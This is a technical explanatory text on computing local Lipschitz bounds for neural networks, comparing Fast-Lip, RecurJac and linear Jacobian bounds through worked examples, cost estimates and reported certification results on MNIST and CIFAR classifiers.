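Each step discards the dependence between the entries of Y. All the entries in a row of Y are functions of the same slopes, but the next sum is bounded as if each entry could reach its extreme value independently of the others. Shi and colleagues describe an interval as a linear bound with zero slope. The interval limits the size of an entry but does not record which slopes make the entry large.

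### The running example in both orders

On [−1, 1], the slopes s1 and s2 are 1, while s3, t1 and t2 are undecided. In output-side order, the first multiplication combines the output weights (1, 1) with the second matrix:

2t1 + t2 lies in [0, 3], t1 + 2t2 lies in [0, 3], and t2 − t1 lies in [−1, 1].

The weights of the first layer are 1, −1 and 1, so the second multiplication gives

J in [0, 3] − [0, 3] + [−1, 1] = [−4, 4],

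and the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 4. For J to equal 4, t1 and t2 would both have to be 1 in the first entry and 0 in the second, and in the third they would have to be 0 and 1. Maximizing over independent slopes without this contradiction gives 1, so the whole excess comes from forgetting that the three entries share t1 and t2.

In input-side order, the first multiplication gives the derivatives of y1 and y2. The first is 1 − s3, which lies in [0, 1], and the second is −1 + s3, which lies in [−1, 0]. Both output weights are 1, so

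J in [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1],

and the bound is 1, the true constant. This order also forgets a dependence, since both entries are functions of s3, but here that does no harm.

The two orders give different results because cancellation happens at different stages. The neurons h1 and h2 are always on, and their contributions to the derivative of y1 are 2 and −1. Input-side order adds these while they are still exact numbers. Output-side order starts with the undecided neurons of the second layer, which turn the coefficients of h1 and h2 into separate intervals, both [0, 3]. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, even when the underlying quantities rise and fall together.

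Restricting the inputs to [−1, 1] does not improve the output-side bound. If all five neurons are undecided, both orders give a bound of 4. Knowing that h1 and h2 are always on reduces the input-side bound to 1 but leaves the output-side bound at 4, because, as the table of ranges shows, an always-on neuron and an undecided neuron have the same range when [a, c] contains 0. Knowing that a neuron is always on therefore helps only if the interval for its entry excludes 0, whereas an always-off neuron removes its term whatever the interval.

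On the smaller region [−0.4, −0.2], Fast-Lin fixes every neuron. All the intervals have zero width, so both orders give the exact constant, 1. With interval pre-activation bounds, which leave t1 and t2 undecided there, the output-side bound is 3 and the input-side bound is still 1.

### Neither order always wins

Transposing the weight matrices of the running example and reversing their order gives a network for which the output-side bound is the tighter one. Let g1 = relu(x) and g2 = relu(x + 0.5), and let

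f = relu(2g1 + g2 + 1) − relu(g1 + 2g2 + 1) + relu(g2 − g1 − 0.25).

On [−1, 1], both first-layer neurons are undecided. In the second layer, the first two neurons are always on and the third is undecided. Output-side order now processes the always-on neurons first and gives the true constant, 1, while input-side order gives 4. Again, one can compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

The example suggests starting from whichever end of the network has more fixed neurons. In a deep network this is usually the input end, because pre-activation bounds loosen from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected starting there to give tighter bounds, and they found that with their own method, RecurJac, the bounds were typically slightly tighter.

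### Cost

For image classifiers, output-side order takes less computation, because its partial products have one row per output, while those in input-side order have one column per input, and an image has far more pixels than there are classes. When Fast-Lip certifies a decision against one particular wrong class, it needs only a single row, because it replaces the last weight matrix with the difference between that matrix's rows for the predicted class and the wrong class.

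For a classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, multiplying one row through the remaining matrices takes 2 × 1,024² + 1,024 × 784, or about 2.9 million multiplications. Starting from the input takes about 1.64 billion, nearly 570 times as many. If a network had more outputs than inputs, starting from the input would take fewer multiplications.

These counts are for ordinary matrix products, and using intervals raises them by a constant factor. Let A and B contain the lower and upper bounds on Y_ji s_i, and let W⁺ and W⁻ contain the positive and negative entries of the next weight matrix, with zeros elsewhere. The new lower bounds are AW⁺ + BW⁻ and the new upper bounds are BW⁺ + AW⁻, so each layer takes four matrix products. The total grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the method doesn't enumerate the 2^n combinations of slopes.

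The pseudocode in the 2018 paper works from input to output, but the text recommends working from output to input because it is faster, and the reference code does this. Most of the arithmetic then goes into computing the pre-activation ranges. For these, Fast-Lin needs a row for every neuron rather than one for every output, so with layers of 1,024 neurons it multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, and each product takes about 1.07 billion multiplications.

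By this count, Fast-Lip should take only slightly longer than Fast-Lin. With changes measured in the ∞-norm, both methods took about 1.1 seconds per image on a three-layer network for handwritten digits, using one processor core. But on three deeper networks for colour photographs, Fast-Lip took about three times as long as Fast-Lin, and up to 119 seconds.

### The 2018 tests

Weng and colleagues judged the bounds by the radius they certify, which is the largest change to the input for which the Lipschitz bound proves that the classifier's decision stays the same. A smaller Lipschitz bound gives a larger radius. For each network, they took 100 correctly classified test images, picked a random wrong class for each, and searched for the largest certifiable radius by bisection in at most 15 steps.

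They compared Fast-Lip with the norm product and with Fast-Lin, which can also certify a decision directly by bounding the difference between the two class scores. They also ran an attack that searches for a small change that does alter the decision. The distance it finds is an upper limit on the true radius. For networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, the average radii in the ∞-norm were:

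| Layers | Norm product | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00263 | 0.02512 | 0.03083 | 0.1291 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.01236 | 0.02216 | 0.1484 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.00264 | 0.00823 | 0.1303 |

The layer counts probably include the output layer, since the paper defines an m-layer network as having m − 1 hidden layers. The networks in the table would then have one, two and three hidden layers. But according to a remark in the appendix, the four-layer network has 4,096 hidden neurons, which would mean four hidden layers. The four-layer Fast-Lip figure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.00145 for what appears to be the same test.

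From two layers to four, the Fast-Lip radius shrinks by a factor of about 9.5 and the Fast-Lin radius by a factor of 3.7. The distance found by the attack, which is only an upper limit on the true radius, hardly changes. The true radius may have fallen somewhat, but most of the shrinkage is probably due to looser bounds.

Weng and colleagues attribute it to the last few layers, where many neurons are likely to be undecided. When the calculation starts from the output side, these layers come first. Most of the intervals then already contain 0, so it no longer matters whether a neuron in an earlier layer is always on or undecided. The calculation therefore makes little use of what Fast-Lin computed about the region for the earlier layers, except for which neurons are always off.

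The intervals also widen quickly from that point. If every entry in a row of Y lies between −r and r and no neuron is always off, the next entry can be as large as r Σ_i |w_ik|, with no cancellation between positive and negative weights. For 1,024 weights of equal size and random sign, the sum of absolute values is typically around 32 times the absolute value of the ordinary sum. Trained weights are not random, so the actual factor may be smaller, but such a factor can arise at every layer, and the factors multiply.

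On deeper networks the gap to Fast-Lin was wider still. For networks trained on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, the ∞-norm results were:

| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00030 | 0.00170 | 0.0235 |
| 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00007 | 0.00090 | 0.0187 |
| 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00008 | 0.00134 | 0.0218 |

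The norm product gave 0.00000 on all three. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that Fast-Lip certifies non-trivial radii only for networks with fewer than four layers.

### How the norm and the training change the result

The ranking of the methods depends on the norm. For changes measured in the 1-norm, Fast-Lip certified an average radius of 5.10 on the two-layer MNIST network, compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin and 4.47 for a linear-programming method that took 34 times as long as Fast-Lip. A likely reason is that, for a single output, the Lipschitz constant in this norm is the largest absolute value that any entry of the gradient reaches in the region. Bounding the entries separately therefore loses nothing, even if they peak at different inputs. With one hidden layer, Fast-Lip exactly solves the problem with independent slopes in this norm.

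In the 2-norm, interval bounds can be looser than the norm product, and Fast-Lip sometimes certified a smaller radius. On the four-layer MNIST network, Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.065 and the norm product 0.177. On the six-layer CIFAR network, the radii were 0.0033 and 0.0108. Weng and colleagues report these figures but write that Fast-Lip outperforms the norm product.

Training can affect the looseness of Fast-Lip as much as depth does. Weng and colleagues tested networks after adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. For the four-layer MNIST network, this raised the Fast-Lip radius from 0.00145 to 0.05048 and the Fast-Lin radius from 0.00822 to 0.11209. The Fast-Lin radius had been 5.7 times the Fast-Lip radius and was now 2.2 times as large. The network's test accuracy fell from 98.6% to 98.1%.

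### Comparison with exact radii

The attack gives only an upper limit on the radius, so measuring the looseness requires exact radii. Weng and colleagues obtained these with Reluplex, a solver that finds the smallest change that alters a decision, but only for networks with 20 neurons per layer. In the ∞-norm, the exact radius was 2.9 times the Fast-Lip radius for two layers and 4.8 times for three. For Fast-Lin, the factors were 2.5 and 3.0. On the three-layer network, Reluplex averaged 11.6 hours per image and Fast-Lip about 5 milliseconds.

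Fast-Lip runs in polynomial time, which limits how accurate it can be on every network. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the smallest perturbation, measured in the 1-norm, that changes the network's decision, where n is the number of neurons. The proof encodes the set-cover problem, finding the fewest sets that together contain every element, as a ReLU network. Each input stands for a set, and the output becomes positive only when the sets whose inputs have been raised contain every element.

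## RecurJac: using known signs to recover what intervals lose

Fast-Lip computes intervals for the entries of the partial Jacobian as if they were unrelated, although they all depend on the same slopes. RecurJac, which Zhang and colleagues published later in 2018, keeps part of that dependence by using known signs.

Suppose we want the largest value of the product y·s·w, where y is an entry of the partial Jacobian, s is the slope of the neuron it meets and w is a weight. If y is never negative in the region and w is positive, the product is largest when s is largest, whatever the value of y, so we can replace s with its upper limit, which is a constant. The weight matrices on either side of the neuron then have nothing nonlinear between them, and we can multiply them into one. This leaves the same problem for a network with one layer fewer, which the method can solve recursively.

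### One step of the algorithm

Take a single output and one hidden layer. Let y_i be the derivative of the network's output with respect to the output of neuron i in that layer, s_i the slope of the neuron, and w_ik the weights leading into it. We need an upper and a lower bound on each entry of the next partial product,

Σ_i y_i s_i w_ik.

Each y_i is itself a sum over the neurons of the following layer, one step closer to the output. If neuron q of that layer has slope t_q and derivative g_q, and v_qi is the weight from neuron i to neuron q, then

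y_i = Σ_q g_q t_q v_qi.

Fast-Lip discards this formula and keeps only an interval [a_i, c_i] for y_i. RecurJac discards it only for neurons whose interval contains both negative and positive numbers, which leaves the sign of y_i unknown. For these neurons, y_i s_i lies between a_i u_i and c_i u_i, where u_i is the upper limit of the slope. The lower limit of the slope doesn't affect these bounds, because both extremes occur at the largest slope.

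If a_i ≥ 0 or c_i ≤ 0, the sign is known, and RecurJac fixes the slope. For the upper bound it uses the largest slope when y_i and w_ik have the same sign and the smallest slope when they have opposite signs. For the lower bound it does the reverse. Write ŝ_ik for the slope chosen for the upper bound. Summing only over neurons of known sign,

Σ_i y_i s_i w_ik ≤ Σ_i y_i ŝ_ik w_ik = Σ_q g_q t_q v̂_qk, where v̂_qk = Σ_i v_qi ŝ_ik w_ik.

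The equality comes from substituting the formula for y_i and changing the order of summation. The result has the same form as that formula, with the merged weights v̂ in place of v. RecurJac bounds it in the same way, using intervals where the sign of g_q is unknown and merging the rest into the next matrix. The recursion ends when only one hidden layer is left, because the derivatives there are the output weights and the formula for one hidden layer applies. Adding the interval part to the recursive part gives the bound for the entry.

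The method bounds each entry separately, so the same neuron can safely take its largest slope in the bound for one input and its smallest in the bound for another. But the signs of the y_i also depend on the output, so each output needs its own pair of merged matrices, one for the upper bounds and one for the lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the algorithm once for each output.

### The order of the calculation

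In output-side order, the whole calculation goes as follows:

1. Bound every pre-activation and convert the ranges to slope ranges. Zhang and colleagues use CROWN for this, but any sound method will do.
2. For the last hidden layer, read the derivatives from the last weight matrix. They are constants, so every sign is known.
3. For the layer before it, apply the formula for one hidden layer.
4. For each earlier layer in turn, and finally for the inputs, carry out the step above, including its recursive calls, and store the resulting intervals.

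The recursive calls reuse the signs found in earlier rounds, so they don't need new intervals for the g_q. They can do this because merging changes only the matrix nearest to the input, and the derivatives with respect to later layers don't depend on that matrix.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, there is nothing to merge, so RecurJac gives the same bounds as Fast-Lip. With more layers, RecurJac's bounds on the Jacobian entries are never looser than Fast-Lip's if both methods use the same pre-activation ranges and the same order. This is because merging adds coefficients before taking the worst case, and the worst case of a sum is at most the sum of the worst cases.

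Fixing a slope by its sign does not loosen the bound if the slopes can vary independently. So if all the signs are known at every layer, RecurJac finds the exact largest and smallest values of each entry over independent slopes, without checking all 2^n combinations. Fast-Lip can be loose even then. For given slope ranges, any looseness in RecurJac's bounds on an entry comes from derivatives of unknown sign.

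### The running example

On [−1, 1], output-side order starts as in Fast-Lip, with the derivatives of f with respect to the first-layer outputs:

2t1 + t2 in [0, 3], t1 + 2t2 in [0, 3], t2 − t1 in [−1, 1].

The first two entries have a known sign. They are multiplied by the first-layer weights 1 and −1, and both slopes are 1 in any case, so the upper and lower merged weights are equal. The merged weight is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1 for y1 and 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1 for y2. The two entries therefore contribute t1 − t2, which lies in [−1, 1]. Fast-Lip subtracted one entry's interval from the other's and got [−3, 3].

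The third entry has unknown sign. Its neuron is undecided, so it still contributes [−1, 1]. The total is

J in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2],

and the Lipschitz bound falls from 4 to 2. The true constant is 1, and the remaining excess comes from the unknown-sign part. To reach 2, t1 − t2 would have to be 1 in the merged part and −1 in the third entry. RecurJac can't detect this contradiction because it has replaced the third entry with an interval.

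The table compares the two methods in output-side order. On the last two regions, both methods use interval bounds for the pre-activations, and these bounds leave t1 and t2 undecided.

| Region | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| [−1, 1] | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| [−0.4, −0.2] | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Over all inputs, merging doesn't help. The upper bound uses slope 1 for the first neuron and slope 0 for the second, so their contributions don't cancel. Once the region is small enough to prove that both neurons are always on, RecurJac can use this to tighten its bound, whereas Fast-Lip's output-side bound stays at 4.

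On [0, 1] all three first-layer neurons are always on. Merging all three entries would give the weights 0 and 0, and therefore the exact constant. But RecurJac chooses which entries to merge based only on the sign of the derivative, so it uses an interval for the third entry even though the slope multiplying it is fixed. Shi and colleagues identify this as an avoidable source of looseness, in addition to the intervals used for undecided neurons. In their framework, RecurJac is a special case of linear bounds on the Jacobian.

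In input-side order, all the signs on [−1, 1] are known, and RecurJac gives the true constant, as Fast-Lip already did. For the mirrored network in the previous section, the results are reversed, with 1 in output-side order and 2 in input-side order. So with RecurJac, too, neither order always gives the tighter bound.

### Which activation functions it covers

RecurJac needs an activation function that is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, with slopes between 0 and some constant C. Zhang and colleagues list ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh and arctan among the functions that qualify. (Strictly, the function must also be Lipschitz. The Cantor function is continuous and has slope 0 almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1.)

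The sign rule requires non-negative slopes, since a negative slope would reverse the sign of the product. This excludes GELU, an activation function common in language models, because GELU decreases for some negative inputs. The rule could probably be adapted, but the published formulas do not cover this case.

Pre-activation bounds never fix the slope of a sigmoid or tanh neuron to a single value, but RecurJac can still replace the slope with one end of its range whenever the sign of the derivative is known. It can therefore merge layers even in a network where every slope varies.

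Max-pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs using the identity given earlier, max(a, b) = relu(a − b) + relu(b) − relu(−b). For a group of four values, this means splitting them into two pairs, taking the maximum of each pair, and then taking the maximum of the two results. In general, pooling over groups of n values adds a number of layers proportional to log n to the network.

The rewriting can also loosen the bound. The last two terms add up to b, so their true derivative with respect to b is 1. But if the range of b includes both positive and negative values, both ReLUs are undecided, and if their slopes can vary independently between 0 and 1, their combined derivative can be anything from 0 to 2. This problem disappears when the pooling follows a ReLU layer and the bounds on b exclude negative values.

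### An extra step for the ∞-norm

The Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm depends on the row sums Σ_k |J_k|. Zhang and colleagues apply the same merging to these sums to get a tighter bound than entrywise bounds give.

They split the row into entries whose sign is known from their final intervals and entries whose sign is not. An entry of unknown sign contributes its largest absolute value, M_k, as before. For the others, the absolute value is either J_k or −J_k throughout the region, so their sum is linear in the entries:

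Σ (J_k where J_k ≥ 0) − Σ (J_k where J_k ≤ 0) = Σ_r y_r s_r ω_r,

where r runs over the neurons of the first hidden layer and

ω_r = Σ (w_rk where J_k ≥ 0) − Σ (w_rk where J_k ≤ 0).

The right-hand side has the same form as a single entry of the Jacobian, for an imaginary input connected to the first layer with weights ω_r. One more call to the algorithm therefore gives an upper bound for it. The call handles a single column of weights, so it adds little to the total computation.

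This step does nothing for the running example, which has only one input. It does help with the maximum function, which earlier served to show how loose entrywise bounds can be. On a region where x2 is positive and either input may be the larger,

max(x1, x2) = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2).

If s is the slope of the first ReLU, the gradient is (s, 1 − s). Each entry lies in [0, 1], so the entrywise bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2. But both entries have a known sign, so the first neuron's weights, 1 and −1, cancel in ω. The second neuron has ω = 1 and is always on, so the new bound is 1, which is exact.

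This step could matter much more for images, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results without it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Fast-Lip comes from it. The step works only for the ∞-norm, because the other p-norms don't reduce to row sums in the same way.

### Cost

Zhang and colleagues say that RecurJac takes at most H times as much computation as Fast-Lip for a network with H weight matrices. The factor of H comes from the recursion. Fast-Lip takes one step per layer, while RecurJac's bound for a given layer may need a chain of up to H − 2 merges that runs all the way to the output. For H = 10, the chains contain 36 merges in total, which doubles to 72 because the lower and upper bounds need separate matrices.

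At each level, the pseudocode in the published conference version makes two recursive calls, each returning a lower and an upper bound, and discards one bound from each pair. A literal implementation would double the number of calls at every level, so its running time would grow exponentially with depth. To keep the running time polynomial, the program has to compute only the bound it will use from each pair.

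A merge also takes much more arithmetic than a step of Fast-Lip, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a row and a matrix. With layers of 1,024 neurons, it can take 1,024 times as many multiplications. The factor of H therefore makes sense only for the total running time, which for both methods includes the matrix products used to compute the pre-activation bounds. By this count, RecurJac should take a small multiple of Fast-Lip's total time for one output.

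In input-side order, the algorithm runs once for every input, or 3,072 times for a CIFAR photograph. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a variant that starts from the outputs of the first hidden layer to save memory when there are many inputs.

They timed all the versions on their largest network, a CIFAR classifier with ten layers. One local Lipschitz constant took, on average, on one processor core:

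| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | 2.4 seconds |
| RecurJac, output-side order | 10.5 seconds |
| RecurJac, input-side order | 1 hour |
| RecurJac, input-side order from the first hidden layer | 5 hours |

Both versions of the paper print "FastLin" next to the 2.4 seconds. This is almost certainly a misprint for Fast-Lip, since Fast-Lin bounds outputs, not Lipschitz constants, and Fast-Lip is the baseline in the rest of the experiment.

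The output-side version took 4.4 times as long as Fast-Lip, well below the limit of 10. The input-side version took about 340 times as long as the output-side one. The variant meant to save memory was even slower, although the first hidden layer has only 2,048 neurons. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

The extra hours brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues report only that the input-side bounds are sometimes better, and point to the network with the fewest layers of the four they tested.

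### Comparison with Fast-Lip

The comparison comes from the plots of bound against radius described earlier, which cover four networks:

| Data | Layers | Activation | Neurons in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | tanh | 50 each |
| MNIST | 7 | ReLU | 1,024, 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 |
| MNIST | 10 | leaky ReLU | 20 each |
| CIFAR | 10 | ReLU | 2,048, 2,048, 1,024, 1,024, 512, 512, 256, 256, 128 |

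Fast-Lip does not cover tanh, so the comparison rests on the other three. The radii, in the ∞-norm, ran from 0.001 to 1.

At small radii, RecurJac gave much smaller bounds on all three networks. Zhang and colleagues report a gap of up to two orders of magnitude for the ten-layer MNIST network, and of "a few magnitudes" in some of the other cases. They show the results only as curves on a logarithmic scale, so more precise ratios are not available. They used only one image per dataset, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the choice of image.

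The gap is widest at small radii, which makes sense. As a region shrinks, the derivatives vary less, so more of them keep the same sign throughout and RecurJac can merge more neurons. On a large region, most intervals contain 0, so their signs are unknown. If every sign is unknown in the layers before the last hidden one, RecurJac can't merge any neurons, and its entrywise bounds are the same as Fast-Lip's.

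The loss of signs may also explain a sudden jump in the bound for the seven-layer network. The reference code, *RecurJac and CROWN*, includes sample output for one image. The RecurJac bound is 172 at the image itself, 2,157 at radius 0.018 and 368,216 at radius 0.026. The last increase is about 170-fold, although the radius grows by less than half. Once the signs of some derivatives near the output are no longer known, the method has to use intervals for them. These wider intervals can make the signs of earlier derivatives unknown too, so the loss can spread through the network.

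The same code can run Fast-Lip instead of RecurJac with the same pre-activation bounds, so comparing the two isolates the effect of merging. The project's GitHub description now directs users to a newer library, auto_LiRPA, on which Shi and colleagues partly based their program.

RecurJac is much tighter than Fast-Lip but could still be far from the true constant, and Zhang and colleagues give no exact values for comparison. Shi and colleagues later computed some for small networks with 16 inputs, using Jordan and Dimakis's integer-programming method. On a three-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, RecurJac gave 12.38 at radius 0.1, and the exact constant was 12.13. On another with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, both values were 15.49 at radius 0.01. At radius 0.05, RecurJac gave 16.17, and the exact constant was 15.71.

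RecurJac's bounds on these networks were at most 3% too high. The networks are far smaller than the image classifiers above, and the good results probably depend on most signs being known. The exact method took 404 seconds to compute the constant at radius 0.05 and did not finish within 1,000 seconds at radius 0.1, while RecurJac took under 20 seconds at each radius. At radius 0.1, RecurJac's bound was 20.25. A tighter method later gave an upper bound of 16.30 on the true constant, so RecurJac's bound was at least 24% too high.

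## Linear bounds on the Jacobian

On [−1, 1], RecurJac's bound for the running example is twice the true constant, because replacing the derivative t2 − t1 with an interval discards its relationship to the other terms. Linear bounds solved a similar problem for pre-activations by keeping x in the calculation. Shi and colleagues also use them to bound derivatives. They write the chain rule as a sequence of elementary operations, so that software for bounding a network's output can also bound its Jacobian.

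### Backward propagation by hand

The backward substitution that bounded the pre-activations can also bound the network's output. Suppose we want an upper bound for f = relu(y1) + relu(y2) on [−1, 1] and know that y1 and y2 both lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. On that range relu(y) ≤ 0.5y + 0.25, so f ≤ 0.5y1 + 0.5y2 + 0.5. Substituting the formulas for y1 and y2 gives f ≤ 1.5h1 + 1.5h2 − 5.5, since h3 cancels. The two remaining neurons are always on, so h1 = x + 2 and h2 = 2 − x, and the bound becomes 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. The function attains this value at x = −1. Interval arithmetic would add the largest values of relu(y1) and relu(y2) and give a bound of 1.

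### The extended graph

The same substitutions work for any computation graph, meaning a list of elementary operations in which each takes the results of earlier ones. The program only needs a linear upper and lower bound for each operation. The chain rule is also such a list. For a network with one output, let G_l be the row of derivatives of the output with respect to the outputs of layer l. Then

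G_{H−1} = W_H,

G_{l−1} = G_l D_l W_l for l = H − 1, ..., 1,

J = G_0, and ‖J‖∞ = Σ_k |J_k|.

If there are several outputs, the method bounds each row of the Jacobian separately and takes the largest result.

Shi and colleagues add these operations to the network's computation graph. The original part, the forward graph, computes the pre-activations from the input. The added part, the backward graph, starts from the last weight matrix, uses the slopes in D_l from the forward graph, and ends with the norm. A program can build the backward graph automatically by traversing the network, much as it would to compute a gradient.

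The bounds travel through the backward graph against its direction, from the norm to J, then to G_1, G_2 and so on. At each stage, the norm is at most a linear function of the current derivatives:

‖J‖∞ ≤ G_l a_l + c_l,

where a_l is a column of coefficients and c_l a number. At the last stage G_{H−1} is the constant W_H, so the right-hand side is a number too, and that number is the Lipschitz bound.

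The program first needs ranges for the intermediate quantities, which are the pre-activations in the forward graph and the entries of every G_l in the backward graph. It finds a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each entry of G_l by starting the propagation at that entry instead of at the norm. Each layer starts its own passes through all the later layers, so the number of steps grows with the square of the depth, as in RecurJac. The limits on the entries of J can also be used on their own, for example to prove that the output never falls when a certain input rises.

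Multiplication by a weight matrix is linear, so it needs no approximation. That leaves two nonlinear operations to approximate: the absolute value in the norm and the multiplication of a derivative by a slope.

### The absolute value

Let v be an entry of the Jacobian with L ≤ v ≤ U. We need only an upper bound on |v|. Since |v| is a convex function, its graph lies on or below the chord that joins its endpoints:

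|v| ≤ |L| + (|U| − |L|)(v − L)/(U − L).

(If L = U, then |v| = |L|.) When the sign of v is known, the chord coincides with v or −v, so the bound is exact. RecurJac's extra step for the ∞-norm is also exact in this case. When the sign is unknown, RecurJac uses the larger of |L| and |U|, which is a horizontal line that meets the chord at one end.

The chord can help even if no entry has a known sign. Take

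f(x1, x2) = −x1 + 2x2 + 3 relu(x1 − x2)

on a region where either input may be the larger. The gradient is (2, −1) where x1 is larger and (−1, 2) where x2 is larger, so the Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm is 3. Each entry lies in [−1, 2], and constants give a bound of 2 + 2 = 4. The chord on [−1, 2] is (v + 4)/3. Adding it up for both entries gives (J_1 + J_2 + 8)/3, and since J_1 + J_2 is always 1, the bound is exactly 3.

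If L = −U, the chord is horizontal as well and has no advantage over the constant.

### The product of a derivative and a slope

Now let v be the derivative of the output with respect to some neuron's output, and s the slope of that neuron. If the neuron is fixed, then vs is v or 0, and the bounds pass straight through. If it is undecided, s can be anything from 0 to 1, so vs lies somewhere between 0 and v. Whatever the sign of v,

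min(v, 0) ≤ vs ≤ max(v, 0).

The right-hand side is relu(v) and the left-hand side is −relu(−v), so the chord that bounds a ReLU from above works here too:

| Range of v | Lower bound on vs | Upper bound on vs |
|---|---|---|
| L ≥ 0 | 0 | v |
| U ≤ 0 | v | 0 |
| L < 0 < U | L(U − v)/(U − L) | U(v − L)/(U − L) |

For v in [−1, 1], the last row gives 0.5v − 0.5 ≤ vs ≤ 0.5v + 0.5.

Shi and colleagues prove that their lines are the tightest possible. Any other valid upper line lies strictly above theirs at every v between L and U, and any other valid lower line lies strictly below theirs. They prove this case by case, by contradiction, but a shorter argument works. At v = L < 0 the slope may be 0, so an upper line must be at least 0 there. At v = U > 0 the slope may be 1, so the line must be at least U there. Their upper line takes exactly these two values. Any other valid upper line is higher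 at one or both ends and lower at neither, so it is higher everywhere in between. The same argument works for the lower bound.

An ordinary ReLU has no such best lower line. A slope of α = 1 is best for positive pre-activations and α = 0 for negative ones, so α-CROWN has to search for a compromise. The slope product needs no search because a formula gives both lines.

The theorem covers one neuron at a time and assumes that v and s can vary independently. It does not imply that the bound for the whole network is the tightest possible.

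### RecurJac as a special case

When the sign of v is known, the table replaces the slope with 0 or 1 and leaves v in the calculation. Carrying the coefficient of v back through the next layer is then the same arithmetic as RecurJac's merging of two weight matrices. The methods differ where the sign is unknown. There, RecurJac uses the constants

L ≤ vs ≤ U,

which are lines too, but horizontal ones. For v in [−1, 1], the constants allow vs a range of width 2 at every v, while the sloping lines allow a range of width 1.

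Shi and colleagues show in an appendix that their framework, with these constants, gives the same bounds on every derivative as RecurJac, provided the slope ranges are the same. The proof works back from the output one layer at a time. For the bounds to match, the framework must also use the constants for always-on neurons whose derivative has unknown sign, which causes the avoidable looseness mentioned earlier. The last hidden layer is an exception because its derivatives are known numbers.

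With the same slope ranges, the new bound is never looser than RecurJac's in output-side order. This can be proved by induction over the layers, though it doesn't follow from the optimality theorem alone. The main step is to show that back-substitution's bound for a sum is at most the total of its bounds for the terms, whereas using constants amounts to bounding the terms of unknown sign separately. In the published tests the new method was nearly always tighter, but for one network of depth 2 it gave 16.00 without branching, compared with RecurJac's 15.45. The sloping lines cannot be the cause, so the two programs probably computed different pre-activation ranges.

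### The running example

Write v1, v2 and v3 for the derivatives of f with respect to h1, h2 and h3:

v1 = 2t1 + t2, v2 = t1 + 2t2, v3 = t2 − t1.

On [−1, 1] the first two neurons are always on, so J = v1 − v2 + v3 s3. The derivative v3 lies in [−1, 1] and its neuron is undecided, so the upper line gives

J ≤ v1 − v2 + 0.5v3 + 0.5.

Here v1 − v2 = t1 − t2, and substituting v3 = t2 − t1 cancels half of it:

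J ≤ (t1 − t2) + 0.5(t2 − t1) + 0.5 = 0.5(t1 − t2) + 0.5 ≤ 1.

Similarly, the lower line gives J ≥ 0.5(t1 − t2) − 0.5 ≥ −1. The bound on the Lipschitz constant falls from 2 to 1, the true value.

The third neuron is also always on over [0, 1], so J = v1 − v2 + v3 is exactly 0. This table extends the earlier comparison in output-side order. As before, all the methods use interval bounds for the pre-activations on the last two regions.

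| Region | Fast-Lip | RecurJac | Linear bounds | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| [−1, 1] | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| [0, 1] | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| [−0.4, −0.2] | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over all inputs, every neuron is undecided. The upper bound is v1 + 0.5v3 + 0.5 = 1.5t1 + 1.5t2 + 0.5, which reaches 3.5 when t1 = t2 = 1. At that point v3 = 0, so v3 s3 = 0, but the upper line has value 0.5 there. The bound therefore exceeds even the maximum over independent slopes, which is 3. This excess can arise at any undecided neuron whose derivative has unknown sign.

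### Smooth activations

For tanh and sigmoid neurons, whose slopes are never fixed, Shi and colleagues take a range [p, q] for the slope from the pre-activation range and use the fact that

min(pv, qv) ≤ vs ≤ max(pv, qv).

The upper limit is a convex function of v with a bend at 0, like a leaky ReLU, so a chord bounds it from above. If L < 0 < U, the upper line joins (L, pL) and (U, qU), and the lower line joins (L, qL) and (U, pU). The argument about the two endpoints shows that these lines are also the tightest.

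A tanh neuron with pre-activation in [1, 2] has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42, so the lines for v in [−1, 1] are 0.245v − 0.175 and 0.245v + 0.175. RecurJac would use the constants −0.42 and 0.42, which are further apart because they don't depend on the smallest slope. Unlike RecurJac's formulas, the new ones also hold if p is negative, so they cover GELU.

Independent ranges for v and s can still be very loose, because both quantities depend on the same input. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show this. Let

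f(x) = tanh(x + 0.1) − tanh(x) on [1, 2].

The two slopes fall together as x grows, and they never differ by more than 0.061. But the first slope ranges from 0.058 to 0.359 and the second from 0.071 to 0.420, so treating them as independent gives a Lipschitz bound of 0.362, about six times the true constant.

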